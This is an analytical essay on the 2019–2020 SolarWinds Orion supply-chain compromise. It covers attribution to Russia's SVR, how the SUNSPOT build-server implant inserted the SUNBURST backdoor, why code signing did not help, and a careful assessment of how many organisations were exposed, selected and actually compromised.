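# The SolarWinds Orion compromise as evidence of selective state espionage through trusted vendors

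## What happened at SolarWinds in 2019 and 2020

The SolarWinds compromise was an espionage campaign in which intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product made by the American company SolarWinds, and used it to enter the systems of some of the organisations that ran the product. The intruders had access to SolarWinds' systems by early 2019, the tampered updates went out in the spring of 2020, and the campaign became public that December. The United States and the United Kingdom hold Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, responsible, but Russia denies it. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered update. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, estimates that the intruders then hacked fewer than 100 of them.

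### What SolarWinds sold

SolarWinds, a company from Austin, Texas, sells tools that IT departments use to monitor and manage their networks. Few people outside those departments had heard of it before December 2020, although it had more than 300,000 customers, according to a filing it made that month with the US securities regulator (SolarWinds, 2020). About 33,000 of these customers had active Orion maintenance contracts, which entitled them to support and new versions.

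Orion runs on a server inside the customer's network and continually checks the condition of other machines, such as whether a router is up, how full a disk is, or which application has slowed down. An administrator can see the state of the whole network on one screen and, with some parts of the suite, change device settings from there. US federal agencies used it widely for both monitoring and managing devices, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

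Orion needs a network path to nearly everything it monitors, and logins for many of those machines. An intruder who controls the Orion server therefore starts with something close to a map of the network and many of its logins. The server also routinely contacts many other machines throughout the day, so a little more traffic of that kind doesn't look strange.

### Some terms

A *software update* is a new version of a program, or of part of one, that its maker issues to add features or close security holes. Installing updates promptly is standard security advice, and updating Orion was routine for its users. According to NPR journalists in WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack*, customers logged in to SolarWinds' website, typed a password and waited for the update to arrive on their servers.

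A computer uses a *digital signature* to check where such a file comes from. The maker computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed the file and nobody has altered it since. The check cannot detect changes made before the signing. SolarWinds itself signed the tampered updates, so they passed the check.

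A *backdoor* is a hidden program or part of a program that can give an intruder remote access to the computer it runs on. Useful software that contains a backdoor is called a trojan horse.

A *command server* is a machine the attackers run to receive the backdoor's reports and send it instructions. The infected computer usually starts the connection, which helps the attackers because many networks restrict incoming connections much more than outgoing ones. Attackers also commonly disguise this traffic as ordinary traffic.

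One more term covers the whole manoeuvre. In a *supply chain compromise*, someone breaks into a supplier in order to reach the supplier's customers.

### From entry to disclosure

Intruders had broken into SolarWinds by January 2019. The GAO dates the break-in to that month, citing the company's chief executive, and the date agrees with SolarWinds' finding that the intruders had been inside for at least nine months before October 2019. Nobody has established how they got in. SolarWinds narrowed the likely routes to three: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords by brute force, or tricking an employee, for instance with a phishing email. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

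During those months the intruders collected login credentials, read the email of certain employees and studied how the company made its software. They also moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products, though its investigators could not recover the contents to confirm this.

In October 2019 the intruders inserted test code into Orion, apparently to find out whether they could. In February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, SUNBURST. A program that investigators later named SUNSPOT added it while SolarWinds' machines were turning the source code into the finished product, so the stored source code stayed clean. SolarWinds did not notice the backdoor and released several updates containing it, for several versions of Orion. Customers could download them from late March to early June 2020.

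SUNBURST at first did nothing on a customer's server, to avoid attention, but later gathered information about the system and tried to contact the attackers' machines. The operators reviewed the information it sent back and decided case by case whether to continue, pursuing only a minority of customers. They used the backdoor to install more malicious programs on those customers' systems, then tried to obtain legitimate credentials and accounts, which would let them keep their access even if the customer removed Orion. The GAO reports that they had access to systems and data for several months before anyone identified signs of a breach.

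FireEye, an American security company whose business included investigating break-ins at other firms, discovered the compromise while investigating a break-in at FireEye itself. The GAO, which mentions only "a cybersecurity firm", dates the first evidence to November 2020. In *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Suzanne Spaulding introduced SolarWinds' new chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, and recounted that FireEye told SolarWinds in December that it had traced the break-in to Orion's updates. SolarWinds had announced his appointment earlier the same week.

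Within days, SolarWinds wrote to its roughly 33,000 Orion customers to disclose the compromise. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian government networks, ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion or switch off the machines that ran them.

The operators also had ways in other than Orion. US officials have consistently described a wider campaign that used the backdoor "among other techniques", in the GAO's phrase, so the campaign may have hit some organisations without using Orion. Writers on the case often confuse the campaign's full list of victims with those hit through Orion.

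### Who was responsible

American officials assigned responsibility gradually, in increasingly firm language. In December 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia was "clearly" responsible, according to ITPro's *US, UK say Russia was behind SolarWinds hack*. President Trump suggested that same month that it might have been China.

The first considered finding came on 5 January 2021, in a *Joint Statement* by CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The four agencies attributed "most or all" of the recently discovered intrusions to an actor "likely Russian in origin", but did not name an intelligence service. They believed that this "was, and continues to be, an intelligence gathering effort", and wrote that the FBI was still analysing evidence "to determine further attribution".

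On 15 April 2021 the new administration formally named the SVR as the perpetrator in the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), which added that the US intelligence community had "high confidence" in that assessment. The same day, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology organisations for supporting Russian intelligence. *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) described two of them, Pasit and a research institute known as SVA, as having done research and development for the SVR's cyber operations, but did not claim that either had worked on the Orion backdoor.

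The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, the successor to the part of the KGB that spied abroad. A UK government press release from that April day, *Russia*, lists the SVR's usual targets as governments, diplomats, think tanks, health care and energy. The SVR is separate from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which the U.S. Treasury blames for openly destructive attacks such as the NotPetya malware attack.

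The SVR's hackers have several names because security firms label a group by the activity they observe, often long before anyone knows who is behind it. The older names are APT29, Cozy Bear and The Dukes. FireEye tracked the Orion intruders as UNC2452, and Microsoft called them Nobelium and later Midnight Blizzard.

Allied support for the American finding varied in strength. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made its own assessment that the SVR was "highly likely" to have broken into Orion and carried out the targeting that followed. The effect in Britain was small, and a second release, the UK government's *Russia*, puts the number of public bodies targeted in the low single digits. The European Union was more careful and cited the American conclusion without offering its own. Its declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om solidaritet med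 USA* (2021), expresses solidarity over an operation "which, the United States assesses, has been conducted by the Russian Federation". Norway joined the declaration a week later. Schuetze and de Liedekerke's *The EU's Response to SolarWinds* points out that the EU also did not condemn the campaign, and that it had previously imposed cyber sanctions only after at least two member states had made an attribution.

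### How good the public evidence is

The public evidence about *what* happened is good. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, published a detailed description of SUNSPOT, and the US agencies released technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the intruders in their own systems. Outsiders could check a fair amount of this.

Neither the White House nor the Treasury explained how the intelligence agencies concluded that the SVR was behind the intrusions. When the government named the SVR, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory titled "Russian SVR Targets U.S. and Allied Networks", but the White House described it as covering the software flaws that the SVR exploits and how to defend against them. Later official reports add little. When the GAO writes that the federal government "confirmed" the actor to be the SVR, it cites the White House's *Background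 Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a briefing for journalists on the day of the announcement. The GAO report therefore repeats the government's conclusion and should not count as a second source for it.

This silence is normal, because an intelligence service that publishes its evidence may lose the source. But it means readers outside government have to take the attribution to the SVR partly on trust. The British assessment supports the attribution, though less than a fully independent one would, because British and American agencies share a great deal of intelligence. The choice of victims also fits the SVR's record. The UK government says the SVR has targeted European and NATO foreign and defence ministries since at least 2011, and research institutes and think tanks since at least 2015, although other countries' spies are interested in foreign ministries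 too.

Sergei Naryshkin, the director of the SVR, the accused service, rejected the charge in May 2021, telling the BBC that the claims were "like a bad detective novel". According to RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack*, he added that he would be "flattered" if his service had done it, but could not take credit for other people's creative achievements. He also said the tactics resembled those of American and British agencies. In BBC's *Russia spy chief suggests West behind SolarWinds cyber-attack*, the interviewers took him to be suggesting that Western intelligence might have orchestrated the operation. RFE/RL's account of the interview contains no evidence that it did.

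The attribution to the SVR is probably right. Two governments have endorsed it in strong terms, and the only competing account is a hint from the accused. A weaker claim, that *some* state's intelligence service ran the operation, has more support in the public record and is mostly sufficient for understanding how states use vendors. SolarWinds, which had no need to name a country, concluded from the techniques that the attacker was a state seeking information.

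The White House said the compromise had made it possible to spy on "or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems, and the GAO judged that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The operators left most of those systems alone. What does it show that a state reached thousands of organisations through one vendor and pursued so few of them?

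## What makes a vendor trusted, and how that trust was used

The tampered updates reached thousands of organisations because those organisations had, in effect, agreed in advance to run whatever SolarWinds sent them. Most organisations have such an arrangement with several suppliers, which makes those suppliers worth breaking into.

Security engineers often call a supplier trusted because its failure could compromise security, whereas people usually mean that they think well of it. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson adopts the NSA's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his hypothetical example, an NSA employee sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted because he is in a position to do the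 damage, but he isn't trustworthy.

A *trusted vendor* is a supplier whose code runs, or whose accounts operate, inside a customer's systems without a fresh check each time. The definition depends on standing permission, not on reputation. The maker of an obscure program that updates itself on a client's payroll server is a trusted vendor, even if nobody at the client could name the maker. A famous law firm that emails the client a memo is not, because someone reads the memo and decides what to do about it.

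An administrator had to fetch and install each Orion update, and the computer could verify its signature. Neither step was "a fresh check" in the definition's sense, because neither involved looking at what the new code did. Few customers could have done that, since Orion was a large commercial product and SolarWinds shipped it in compiled form, which people cannot easily read. They would also have had to repeat the inspection for every new release, and software depends on a continual stream of patches and updates, as Herr, Loomis and colleagues point out in *Broken trust*. Standing permission is a shortcut, but it's hard to see how most organisations could run other people's software without it.

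The customer also decides how much access to give the software. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges". A customer that lets the Orion server log in everywhere as an administrator trusts SolarWinds far more than one that runs the same version but only lets it read a few status reports.

### Four ways to abuse a vendor's position

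The SolarWinds intruders *tampered with the product*. In this kind of attack, the intruder breaks into the vendor and changes the code before it ships, and customers install the change themselves. The change reaches everyone who installs the affected version, including the many customers who don't interest the intruder.

Other intruders use the vendor's own access. A reseller that sets up a client's cloud email may keep an administrator account there to add users and fix faults, and a software company's support staff may be able to control a customer's machine remotely. Someone who steals the reseller's password can read the client's mail through an account that the client created on purpose, and the activity appears in the client's logs as the reseller's. Intruders who use this method enter customers' systems one at a time, so they choose most of their targets before entry, whereas those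 who tamper with a product choose most of theirs afterward.

An intruder can also *steal a key or certificate that customers accept*. Computers often identify a vendor by a secret key and treat anyone who holds it as the vendor. The SolarWinds operators obtained a certificate that Mimecast, an email security company, had issued to connect its service to customers' Microsoft accounts.

CISA cites a report by the security firm Volexity that the same operators used a previously stolen secret key to get past Duo, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. CISA does not state whose machine the key came from. If the operators broke into the customer's own server to get it and took nothing from Duo's maker, this would not be a case of using a trusted vendor to reach a customer.

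Finally, an intruder can *exploit a flaw in the product* without breaching the vendor. Once someone finds a programmer's mistake, it can be used against any customer who runs the faulty version on a machine the intruder can reach. SolarWinds may itself have been attacked this way, since it lists a flaw in another company's product as one of three possible ways the intruders got in.

Customers should install a vendor's update quickly when it fixes a flaw, but not when someone has tampered with the update. In the spring of 2020, customers who quickly installed the Orion update got the backdoor with it.

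Customers can mistake a backdoor planted in a vendor's software for an accidental vulnerability, and investigators did so in this case. A *Wired* article quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* describes how a team investigating a break-in at the US Justice Department suspected that the hackers had exploited a vulnerability in SolarWinds' software. The team contacted the company and named a file that might be involved. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and the exchange stopped after some weeks. If the engineers were searching the stored source code, they could not have found the backdoor, because the hackers inserted it during the build.

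*New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, which SolarWinds published in January 2021, describes two earlier customer support cases that, with hindsight, might have involved the backdoor. SolarWinds had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. SolarWinds did not name the customer, so it is unclear whether this was the Justice Department case.

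### A package that nobody bought

The word "vendor" suggests a sale, so free software is a hard case for the definition. Developers publish the source code of *open-source* software for anyone to use, usually without charge. Programmers build much of their software from open-source components, or *packages*. A tool fetches each package from a public collection, along with any other packages it needs. A company that uses a package this way has paid nothing and signed no contract. The package's maintainer may be a volunteer who has never heard of the company.

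Under the definition, even this volunteer can be a trusted vendor. If the company's tools fetch the newest version of his package every time they build the company's product, whatever he publishes tonight may be running on the company's machines tomorrow. The same is true of whatever an intruder publishes after taking over his account.

Suppose the company keeps a fixed copy of the package, and one of its programmers reads the changes before replacing it. The copy is still a trusted component in Anderson's sense, because a flaw in it could break the company's security. But the volunteer no longer has standing permission, since he can't put new code into the company's systems until someone there has looked at it. The same person with the same package can therefore be a trusted vendor to one company and not to another, depending on how each company takes in his code, whether or not it pays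 him.

The definition also seems to fit volunteers who give their software away, although "supplier" would be a better word than "vendor". Security specialists already treat commercial and volunteer suppliers as related. CISA labelled the SolarWinds campaign with entries from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Under supply chain compromise, the catalogue lists tampering with software dependencies next to compromise of the software supply chain. The lack of a sale does matter when something goes wrong, because SolarWinds could write to its Orion customers, while a volunteer usually doesn't know who uses his package.

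Computers usually run software that has been built from source code, and the SolarWinds intruders inserted their backdoor during the build process. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source package, but that would not reveal a backdoor added this way.

### How SUNSPOT worked

Programmers write source code, which is text that a program called a *compiler* translates into files a computer can run. A *build* is the full process of turning a product's source code into finished software. Software companies usually run builds automatically on dedicated machines, called the *build environment*. SolarWinds built Orion with MsBuild, a standard Microsoft tool.

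CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* is an analysis of the program that the intruders left on one of SolarWinds' build servers. They had given it a file name that resembles a Windows component, and it started whenever the machine did. A timestamp inside it reads 20 February 2020, the day from which SolarWinds dates the insertion of the backdoor. SUNSPOT first gave itself the rights that Windows demands before one program may read another's memory. It then went through the following steps:

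1. Once a second, it looked through the running programs for MsBuild. The interval had to be short because SUNSPOT needed to change the source code before the compiler read it.
2. When it found MsBuild, it read that program's command line from memory. The command line is the text that tells a program what to work on, and SUNSPOT searched it for the location of the Orion project. If the location wasn't there, SUNSPOT left the build alone.
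3. It computed a *hash* of one Orion source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with a value that the intruders had stored in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. SUNSPOT also checked the hash of its own replacement file, which it kept encrypted, in case the decryption had gone wrong.
4. If both hashes matched, it saved a copy of the original file and moved the replacement, which contained SUNBURST, into its place.
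5. MsBuild then compiled the replacement along with the rest of Orion, as it would have compiled the original.
6. SUNSPOT waited for MsBuild to finish, put the original file back and deleted the saved copy.

Most of these precautions guarded against a failed build. Developers routinely deal with failed builds, and the error message normally names the file at fault. An error in InventoryManager.cs would have led someone at SolarWinds to the file that SUNSPOT had swapped. CrowdStrike thinks such an error would very likely have exposed the intruders.

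This would explain the hash check in step 3. The intruders had prepared their replacement from one particular version of the file. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file since then, the replacement would have undone the edit, and other parts of Orion that relied on it might no longer have compiled. So SUNSPOT did nothing unless the file matched that version exactly. An ordinary edit by an unsuspecting programmer could therefore have stopped the insertion until the intruders prepared a new replacement, but they apparently preferred missing a release to breaking one.

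The intruders also suppressed compiler warnings. A compiler issues warnings about questionable code even when it can compile it, and a developer might notice an unfamiliar one in the build logs. To prevent this, the intruders surrounded their additions with instructions that turned the warnings off and then back on. Those instructions later gave analysts a hint about which parts of the file the intruders had edited.

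Killing SUNSPOT during a build was risky for its operators because it might have left the source code half changed, causing errors that SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. CrowdStrike found that SUNSPOT checked for a signal, probably meant for the operators to send, and would then finish any replacement in progress before exiting.

Some of the concealment was aimed at security staff. SUNSPOT kept its log in an encrypted file disguised as a log from VMware's widely used software. The file's encryption key also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike considers it plausible that the intruders chose the key for that reason, since a security product that searched for it would raise false alarms about the games.

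According to CrowdStrike's analysis, SUNSPOT swaps in an altered source file when an Orion build starts and keeps it there only while the build runs. A developer who opened InventoryManager.cs at any other time would have seen the genuine version. Early press accounts are a little misleading about this trigger. Krebs on Security (2021), for instance, described SUNSPOT as lying in wait until developers accessed particular source files.

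To write SUNSPOT, the intruders had to know which tool built Orion, where the project was, and the exact contents of at least one file. CrowdStrike concludes that they understood the build process before they wrote it. SUNSPOT's effects were also narrow, since SolarWinds found no trace of SUNBURST in more than 70 of its other products.

SolarWinds stressed in January 2021 that its way of building software was common throughout the industry, which suggests that other companies could have been compromised in the same way. The company had an interest in saying so, because a weakness shared by the industry is less embarrassing than one of its own. However, CrowdStrike's analysis partly supports the claim. The malware looked for a project location and hashes specific to Orion, but watching for a standard build tool and swapping a file at the right moment would work at many companies if the intruder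 could first get onto the build server.

### Assurances that held and did not help

Software companies and their customers rely on several assurances that a product is what it should be. At least three of these remained true at SolarWinds throughout the compromise.

The first concerns the code in SolarWinds' *source code repository*, the central store where programmers keep the code and the history of changes to it. The intruders did not alter this code. Many companies have a second programmer read each change before it enters the repository, but reviewers at SolarWinds could have read every line of Orion there without finding SUNBURST.

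Source review is still useful. The intruders had spent months in SolarWinds' development environment, and adding the backdoor to the repository would presumably have been simpler than writing SUNSPOT. They may have avoided the repository because it keeps a record of each change, which any colleague can look up. If so, review and record-keeping pushed them into a more laborious method. But review only checks the source code that goes into a build, and customers install the compiled software.

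Reading the finished product's code would have been a better test, though not an easy one. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack*, the intruders added only a few lines to an existing part of Orion, enough to start the backdoor alongside the normal program without disturbing it. The backdoor itself was almost 4,000 lines long, and its name, OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, blended in with the names around it. Microsoft's analysts thought a reader could easily overlook the small change. An automated comparison of the product with its source code would have been more likely to reveal the backdoor, because the source code didn't contain those almost 4,000 lines. SolarWinds has since rebuilt its build process to check for such insertions.

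The tampered updates had valid signatures because SolarWinds itself had signed them, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), one of the backdoored files carried a SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020.

A signature shows that nobody has altered a file since it was signed and identifies who controlled the code at that time, as *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards agency, explains. SolarWinds controlled the tampered updates only in a limited sense, because it held and signed the files but somebody else had decided part of their contents.

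A genuine signature does not prove that the signer knew what was in the file, that the file came from reviewed source code, or that it is safe to run. In remarks broadcast by Texas Public Radio (2021), Adam Meyers, who investigated the case for CrowdStrike, compared this to someone sliding a razor blade in with the peanut butter cups just before the machine seals the package.

Specialists knew of this weakness before SolarWinds. Cooper and colleagues list the theft of a signing key and the signing of malicious code as separate threats. They suggest that the signer could take extra steps to verify the code, or that two or more people could be required to approve each signature. A second approver would probably not have protected SolarWinds, because two people who rely on the same build server will both approve its output unless at least one of them compares the file with something the server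 didn't produce.

The signature helped the intruders. Microsoft (2020) judged that they ran little risk of detection because Orion's signed files were common and trusted. Its analysts also thought the signature made it easier for the backdoor to carry out privileged actions on the customer's server. Systems that use signatures to keep out code from unknown sources tend to accept anything with a valid signature, as they did with SUNBURST.

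Lastly, the tampered updates came from the vendor, and FireEye found them on SolarWinds' own website. The usual advice to download software only from its maker protects against forgeries, but it would not have helped here because this was the genuine product. Once the update was on the server, Orion's legitimate program loaded the backdoored file. The backdoor started before the legitimate code, according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance on recent nation state cyber attacks* (2020), and Orion then behaved as its users expected.

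A careful customer could have checked the signature and the website's address, and accepted SolarWinds' word about its source code, without learning anything about what happened on the build server. Customers didn't have the source code, so they couldn't compare it with the product. Even Microsoft's researchers, who had the backdoored file in December 2020, could at first say only that the intruders had probably got into SolarWinds' "internal build or distribution systems".

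SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor into a version of Orion, and every organisation that installed that version received the same file, whether it was a federal department or a company of no interest to the SVR. The operators could choose targets among these organisations only after the backdoor was on SolarWinds customers' servers.

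## How many organisations were exposed, selected and broken into

The attackers pursued only a minority of the 18,000 customers who downloaded a tampered Orion update. Some customers never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. Most of the rest ran the backdoor, but the attackers took no further interest in them. Some early news reports counted all 18,000 as victims of a hack, which SolarWinds reasonably complained about in May 2021.

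An *exposed* organisation downloaded or installed a tampered update, whether or not anything followed. A *selected* organisation is one the operators marked for a further stage of the attack after its backdoor had contacted their server. A *compromised* organisation is one whose systems the operators then entered.

US officials used two of these words in much the same way. Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told the Senate in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* (2021) that "exposed" organisations had received a malicious version of the software, and that "compromised" ones were those where the intruders had used the backdoor and moved further into the network. He gave no term for the step in between.

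In its technical alert, CISA told any organisation whose backdoor had contacted a second address to assume that the intruders had broken in. This is sensible advice for a defender, but a count based on it would include organisations that the operators selected and never broke into.

### Exposed

SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), filed in December, put the number of Orion customers at about 33,000 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 "may have had an installation" of a tampered version. By May 2021 the company was describing the 18,000 as a count of downloads, taken from its own records. A download is weaker evidence of exposure than an installation, because a customer may download software without installing it.

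Most other published figures for exposure come from this one. Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020), a post by the company's president, Brad Smith, gives "more than 17,000" and cites SolarWinds as its source. Wales and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* also cite SolarWinds.

The FBI's figure is a possible exception. Tonya Ugoretz, the acting head of its Cyber Division, testified at the same hearing as Wales, and her statement, *Understanding and Responding to the Solar Winds Supply Chain Attack* (2021), refers to "more than 16,000" affected customers without explaining the number. The FBI may have left out customers who never installed the update, or it may have had a more exact count of downloads, which would be consistent with "fewer than 18,000". A month later the White House applied the same number to computer systems, which are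 a different unit because one customer can run Orion on several servers.

The operators could choose only among customers that had installed the update on a server with internet access. The number of those customers would be more useful to know, but SolarWinds did not give it. Microsoft could see some of them through its Defender antivirus software, and a world map in Smith's post shows where Defender customers had installed the tampered versions.

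Microsoft also had a chance to make a fuller count. On 14 December 2020 it took control of the internet domain that the backdoors first contacted, so it could detect any that were still running. But KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported the next day that many internet providers and affected companies were already blocking the domain or had disconnected Orion, which may have limited what Microsoft could see.

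### Selected

The SUNBURST backdoor communicated in a way that let outsiders estimate how many organisations its operators had selected. Before a computer contacts a named machine, it normally looks up the machine's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). SUNBURST hid information in the names it looked up, including whether the operators had moved it to a second stage. Some companies and researchers keep records of DNS lookups, known as passive DNS, and could search them for these messages months later.

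*Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*, published in January 2021 by the Swedish network-security company Netresec, is the most detailed public attempt to identify the targets. It used more than 35,000 domain names that backdoors had looked up, which a Twitter user called VriesHd had posted. Netresec decoded them and listed 23 internal network names where the backdoor had reached the second stage, marking nine as confirmed.

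Two of the names on the list belong to Cisco, so there are slightly fewer organisations than names. A name on the list also doesn't prove a break-in. WincoreWindows.local, for example, belongs to a West Virginia maker of windows and doors. Netresec thinks the operators mistook it for part of Microsoft and dropped it when they noticed. If so, the company was selected but probably not broken into.

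Counting second-stage lookups overstates the number of organisations involved, because one organisation can produce several. Netresec traced six lookups published by FireEye to only three organisations, and three of the six came from Pima County in Arizona. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* mentions a list of 45 second-stage names, which likewise should not be counted as 45 victims.

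On the other hand, 23 is probably too low, because passive DNS covers only the lookups that somebody recorded. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky also reported on Securelist that some second-stage requests did not contain the target's name. They could identify those targets only by finding a match among other recorded lookups, so organisations without one stayed anonymous.

Netresec also estimated that about 99.5% of the installed backdoors never reached the second stage and so could not accept commands. The company did not explain how it arrived at this percentage.

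### Compromised

Microsoft published the earliest substantial count on 17 December 2020, four days after SolarWinds wrote to its customers. It said it was notifying more than 40 of its own customers that the attackers had singled them out and compromised them. About 80% were in the United States, and the rest were in seven other countries, including Canada and the United Arab Emirates. IT companies made up 44%, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Compromised 40-plus Microsoft Customers*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was certain that the number would grow.

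Anne Neuberger gave the best-known official figures when she presented the government's response at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) on 17 February. She said that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies "as of today", and that investigators might find more. A month later, Ugoretz reported nine agencies and "fewer than 100 non-government entities".

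In May 2021, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked, based on a statistical analysis of sample DNS data to find how many had servers that communicated with the attackers. Strictly, this measures how many customers were selected rather than broken into, because a server could contact the attackers' second machine without the operators doing anything further on the customer's network.

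At least one early estimate was higher. In early 2021, SecurityWeek's *CISA Says Many Victims of SolarWinds Hackers Had No Direct Link* reported that "a few hundred" organisations had received further malicious programs, without identifying who had counted them.

| Quantity | Figure | Source and date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion customers with active maintenance | About 33,000 | SolarWinds, December 2020 | Customer records |
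| Exposed | Up to 18,000 customers | SolarWinds, December 2020 and May 2021 | Download records |
| Exposed ("affected") | More than 16,000 customers | Ugoretz, March 2021 | Not explained |
| Installed with internet access | No figure given | SolarWinds, May 2021 | None |
| Selected | 23 internal network names | Netresec, January 2021 | Decoded public DNS records |
| Selected | About 0.5% of installed backdoors | Netresec, January 2021 | Not explained |
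| Compromised | More than 40 Microsoft customers | Microsoft, December 2020 | Microsoft's own investigation |
| Compromised | 9 federal agencies, about 100 companies | White House, February 2021 | Known cases; method not explained |
| Compromised | 9 federal agencies, fewer than 100 non-government entities | Ugoretz, March 2021 | FBI investigation |
| Compromised ("hacked") | Fewer than 100 customers | SolarWinds, May 2021 | Inferred from sample DNS data |

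The count of nine compromised federal agencies is the most reliable figure here. The White House had the agencies' clean-up work independently reviewed. The count was still nine when the GAO reported in January 2022, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

Private victims are harder to count. Neuberger said that the intelligence agencies largely cannot see into private networks, and that companies face legal barriers and disincentives to sharing information with the government. Ugoretz warned that the FBI's figures might change as it learned more through legal process or voluntary disclosure.

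Some companies may not know whether they were broken into. CISA advised Orion users to keep their logs for at least 180 days. On 13 December 2020, a company that kept only 180 days of logs would have had records going back to mid-June, but the operators had begun selecting targets by late May.

Some victims also fall outside the official categories of federal agency and private company, including Pima County and Virginia's State Corporation Commission, both marked as confirmed on Netresec's list.

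### How much the agreement is worth

Netresec's percentage seems to fit the other estimates well. If 99.5% of backdoors never advanced, 0.5% did, and 0.5% of 18,000 is 90. SolarWinds put the number at fewer than 100, and the two government counts come to about 109 and at most 108.

But the calculation applies Netresec's percentage, which is for *installed* backdoors, to 18,000 downloads. If only 10,000 of those customers had a working installation, 0.5% would be 50. The percentage could also have come from a much smaller sample. If Netresec divided the selected networks it could see by all the networks it could see, its 23 names would be 0.5% of a sample of about 4,600 backdoors. Selected networks may have been easier or harder to spot in such a sample than the others.

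The estimates also share data. Netresec thanked people who had collected and shared DNS records, including the researcher John Bambenek. Kaspersky started from Bambenek's list and added its own records and other public ones. SolarWinds did not say where its DNS sample came from, so its estimate may rest on some of the same lookups as Netresec's. If so, victims missing from the shared lookups could be missing from both estimates.

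SolarWinds published its estimate last and said it was consistent with those of US government entities and other researchers. Since the company already knew those figures, the match is weaker support than if it had published first. Later reports that repeat SolarWinds' figures add no further support. The GAO's 2022 report, for example, took both the 18,000 and the "fewer than 100" from the company, according to Industrial Cyber.

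SolarWinds had an interest in reporting few victims. Orion brought in about $343 million in the first nine months of 2020, roughly 45% of SolarWinds' revenue, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that the company's shares had fallen 25% within days of the disclosure. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* quotes the estimate from a regulatory filing and reports that the company issued it to correct media reports that all 18,000 had been hacked. The estimate needs support from other sources, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in such a filing.

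Microsoft and the FBI provide some support for the low counts. Microsoft found its 40 or so victims among its own customers, and FBI agents were in direct contact with victims. Neither source had SolarWinds' reason to keep the number small, and Neuberger was arguing for more spending on federal cybersecurity when she gave her count. These counts could easily be off by tens of organisations, perhaps by more, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or so to change the conclusion that only a small share of the exposed organisations were broken into. Even 300 compromised organisations, one reading of SecurityWeek's "a few hundred", would be less than 2% of 18,000.

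### Victims with no link to SolarWinds

Wales told the Wall Street Journal in January 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) quotes the newspaper's wording, which applies the figure to "both the private-sector and government victims". In its statement to SecurityWeek, CISA referred only to "significant numbers". The agency did not clarify whether "no direct connection" covered organisations that had received the tampered update but not used the software.

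The hackers also broke into some organisations without using Orion. The security company Malwarebytes was a target and said it used no SolarWinds products. Wales testified that the intruders had got into some victims' Microsoft 365 accounts before the Orion backdoor went out, and that investigators had not identified how. CISA found that in other cases the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly secured administrator accounts. Volexity reported that the same hackers broke into one American think tank several times, through Orion in only one wave of attacks and by other means in the others.

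Neuberger didn't say whether her "about 100" companies include these victims. Ugoretz's testimony suggests that the figure excludes them, because it presents the nine agencies and the fewer than 100 others as a subset of affected Orion customers. But Wales, at the same hearing, gave the same nine agencies as the total for the whole campaign. If both were right, the intruders compromised no federal agency that lacked the tampered update, which is hard to reconcile with Wales's earlier remark that the 30% applied to government victims too. Those government victims could have been state and local governments, but it is at least as likely that Ugoretz was speaking imprecisely.

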